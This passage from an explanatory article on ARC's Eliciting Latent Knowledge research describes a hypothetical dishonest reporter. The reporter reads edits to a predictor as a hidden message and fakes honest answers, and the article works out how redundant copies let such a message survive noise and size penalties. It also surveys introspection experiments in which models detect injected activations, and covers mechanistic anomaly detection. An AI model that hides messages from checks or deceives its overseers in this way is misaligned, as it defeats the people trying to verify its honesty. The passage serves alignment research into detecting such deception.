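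Shih and colleagues found no similarly small, precise edit in two ordinary language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. Copying in the activation at a single layer from a run that was doing the task correctly had less than 2% of the effect of copying it in at that layer and every later one. The edits that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural difference between the runs. They chose these two tasks because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common the problem is. The small, precise edit worked in a model that they had trained to write its state in a known place, and ARC's list predictor has not been trained that way.

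## How could a dishonest reporter pass, and can the check be repaired?

The check catches a human simulator only if the simulator cannot tell that someone has edited the predictor. The Alignment Research Center described a reporter that can tell, because it treats the edit as a message. The reporter works like this:

1. It inspects the signal, a fixed part of the predictor's computation that has predictable values in ordinary cases.
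2. If the signal looks normal, it simulates a human watching the video and gives that human's answer.
3. If the signal has unusual values, it reads them as a description of a counterfactual, such as "someone removed the diamond by hand".
4. It then simulates a human who has seen the video and is answering questions about that counterfactual.

This reporter never works out what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. It still passes the tests that exposed the ordinary human simulator:

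| Case and question | Direct translator | Ordinary human simulator | Simulator that reads the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intervention removes the diamond. What is the chance that a robber entered? | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| An intervention removes the diamond but leaves the video unchanged. Is the diamond there? | No | Yes | No |
| A robber takes the diamond after undetectable tampering. Is it there? | No | Yes | Yes |

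In the last case nobody has edited the predictor. The signal looks normal, and the reporter says what a deceived viewer would say.

### Why the search selects the message

Suppose the direct translator will say the diamond is missing only after an edit to 40 of the predictor's activations. Suppose also that the signal consists of 64 activations, each of which can be on or off, and that all of them are normally off. The number of ways to switch on one, two or three of them is

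64 + 2,016 + 41,664 = 43,744

Three flips are therefore enough to specify any of 43,744 counterfactuals. ARC's search looks for the smallest edit that works on the reporter under test, so it will flip the signal instead of rewriting the video, which could take millions of changes. If training also penalises reporters that need large edits, the dishonest reporter has an advantage, because it needs 3 changes and the direct translator needs 40.

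The search requires only a particular answer, so it might select the message "an earthquake flattened the building", which also implies that the diamond is missing. The reporter can avoid this if its code uses fewer flips for counterfactuals with narrower effects.

The later answers are consistent because they all come from one simulated human reasoning about one counterfactual. The person judging them uses the same causal model, so she finds nothing wrong. The direct translator may even score worse when it reports causal links that people don't know about.

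Demski's notes contain a version of this objection. In his proposal the reporter makes the edits, so it can write a note in one section of the predictor and read it later. If the person asks for a theft that leaves the video unchanged, the reporter can leave a note to answer as if one had happened, instead of constructing the theft. Training could plausibly produce this kind of code, because it rewards the outputs that write and read the note whenever they agree. In ARC's version the reporter only has to respond to some small edits in the right way, and the search will find those edits.

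The dishonest reporter needs a human simulator and a way to decode messages. Together, these may still be much simpler than a direct translator in the cases ARC worries about. Neither Demski nor ARC showed that training would find such a reporter.

### Attempts to remove the message

Demski pointed out that the dishonest reporter behaves suspiciously because it looks in the same place for every question. Training could penalise this, but the reporter could avoid the penalty by spreading copies of the message around the predictor and reading different copies for different questions. The penalty could also hurt an honest reporter. If the predictor keeps a list of claims, a direct translator might consult the same index every time.

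Another idea is to add random noise after the edit to scramble the message, then penalise reporters whose answers change more under noise in edited cases than in ordinary ones. Copies protect the message here too. Suppose the signal has five copies of each of its 64 activations, and the reporter goes by the majority. A message that used three flips now uses 15. If noise flips each activation with probability 0.01, the chance that it changes the majority anywhere in the signal is about 0.06%. The chance that it hits at least one of the 40 activations in the honest edit is

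1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

If the direct translator's answer depends on all 40, noise will disrupt it far more often. A search for the smallest edit would flip only three of the five copies, leaving no margin, but noise would still destroy the message in only about 8.5% of cases.

Limiting the size of the edit would restrict the number of copies. But in this example the limit has to allow the 40 changes in the honest edit, so the protected message, which needs only 15, still fits. Combining noise with a limit would work better if the honest edit changed a single variable, because a one-flip message has no protection against noise. The combination works badly when facts have no fixed place in the predictor and honest edits are large.

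People could also train reporters separately and have one make the edit while another answers the questions. A human simulator that doesn't know the editor's code will then miss the intervention. However, similar training may lead both reporters to the same code, or one may work out the other's. People also can't tell from a failed test which of the two is dishonest, so they have to penalise both. If one reporter in a thousand is a direct translator, random pairing will match it with a human simulator about 99.9% of the time. The translator will then fail almost as often as the simulators do, so training will barely favour it.

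Compressing the predictor's state before asking the questions looks more promising. Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and an entrant known as "P" won ARC prizes for proposing to compress the state so that a reporter can answer questions from it but cannot work out in detail what a human would believe. If this were combined with Demski's check, one reporter would define the edit on the full state and another would answer from the compressed version. The compressor should discard a note that is irrelevant to the questions.

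The compressor may keep the note if the note is part of information it cannot discard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) raised this difficulty about a different proposal, in which a reporter's answers had to be useful to another AI. A reporter could hide information in its account of things people cannot check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. Tampering leaves many details that people cannot check, because the video doesn't establish what happened. The compressor could also simulate the human and store only what the human would believe. ARC was unsure whether that would be computationally feasible, and thought compression made a bad reporter's job harder.

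Changing only the predictor's inputs would let people inspect each edit. But the opening video has so many pixels that slight changes to a few of them could carry the message without anyone noticing. An honest edit to the inputs may also need to be larger than one to the internal state.

A human simulator can sometimes pass without hiding anything. When a person asks for the diamond to be missing, the reporter in Demski's version might edit the predictor so that the video shows someone taking it. Any viewer would then say the diamond was missing, so the simulator would too. A penalty on large edits discourages this, but the reporter may gain more from plausible answers than it loses to the penalty. Asking for the video to stay unchanged prevents this kind of edit but gives the reporter more incentive to use a hidden note.

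### Can a model detect an edit to its internal state?

Most of these repairs try to keep the reporter from learning about the edit. Experiments on language models are relevant to how hard that might be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested Anthropic's models with a method called concept injection. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

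Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and identified the word in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The standard models gave no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Random patterns had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 out of 100. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection.

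*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable responses, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". A human simulator would need to do better than this to pass the check, because it has to know both that someone has made an edit and which counterfactual applies.

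A model's answers can understate how much information it holds about an edit. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the start of a conversation, and stopped before asking the model about them. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document on how models might detect injections, those probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) suppressed the activation pattern behind a Gemma model's refusals. Its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its rate of false reports rose from zero to 7.3%.

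Experiments with trained readers are closer to the ELK setting, since a reporter learns to read another model's activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had been edited, and they did no better than chance. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, detected the edits with 75.0% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. A model fine-tuned for the task correctly sorted all 100 edited and all 100 unedited cases in a test with new edits.

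Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, edited a model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had been edited. The model chose correctly 89.6% of the time and a linear probe 99.1%. The probe reached 37.2% even on a network with random weights, where guessing would give 11%, so an edit can be detectable in a network that has learned nothing. However, these edits were four times as large as a typical activation, and smaller ones may be harder to detect.

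Training a model to detect edits helps most when the edits resemble those it trained on. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injections. The best model detected 95.5% of injected concepts that were absent from training and identified 71.2%, with no false reports. But one of the trained models detected almost no patterns that pointed in very different directions from those in its training. A reporter trained with Demski's check would see many edits produced by the same method, so it would have a good opportunity to learn what they look like.

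In all these experiments, the researchers chose the edit without regard to how the model would interpret it. In ARC's procedure, the edit depends on the reporter, so if the reporter responds to a code, the search will produce edits that use that code. Low detection rates for edits chosen by researchers are therefore little reassurance about edits defined by the reporter. The researchers also didn't train a reporter against the check, so the experiments don't show whether a reporter would develop such a code.

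### Asking whether the usual explanation still holds

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later turned to an approach that does not use a reporter to define edits, so a reporter has no edit in which to find a message. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes that people collect cases in which the camera shows the diamond because the diamond really is there. They would then look for an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces its forecasts in those cases. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.

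In a new case, they would ask whether the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the video may look the same, but the usual explanation fails because the original arrangement of atoms is no longer there.

Real predictors may have many reasons for forecasting a diamond, and people may not know which are bad. ARC suggested assuming that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the training cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of those cases might then contain all the good ones. If one such set fails to explain a new case, people treat the case as suspicious. Here are some invented figures, with ε set at 0.1%:

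| Why the diamond appears safe | Training set with many attempted thefts | Training set with few attempted thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.9% |
| The vault stops a thief | 9.95% | 0.05% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.05% | 0.05% |

If the training set contains many attempted thefts, people can still explain 99.95% of cases when they leave out tampering, but not when they leave out the vault's defences, so the method flags tampering and accepts the defences. If it contains few attempted thefts, people can leave out either, and the method flags both. It would then flag a clever new defence just as it would a camera trick.

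ARC hoped to reduce this problem by adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, both sensors give their readings because the diamond is safe. A robber has to fake both readings, so they agree for a different reason. Using this distinction in practice depends on a precise account of what an explanation is, which ARC did not have.

Other researchers have tried to compare mechanisms without writing out an explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) starts with a set of inputs on which a model is known to behave normally. It judges whether a new output comes from the same mechanisms by using influence functions, which estimate how much two inputs depend on the same learned parameters. For ELK, this would help only if the predictor handled tampering through noticeably different mechanisms from those it uses in ordinary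 cases.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved towards a more basic problem. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a new focus on understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. In 2026 Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. He wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it was mostly set aside for now, though many colleagues were still optimistic about it.

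Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete (*returning to arc*, Christiano 2026). Those goals include automatically finding explanations of trained models and using them to predict the models' behavior. Christiano still expected such explanations to help train models according to the causes of what they predict, but ARC had done little recent work on this because finding the explanations was probably the main bottleneck.
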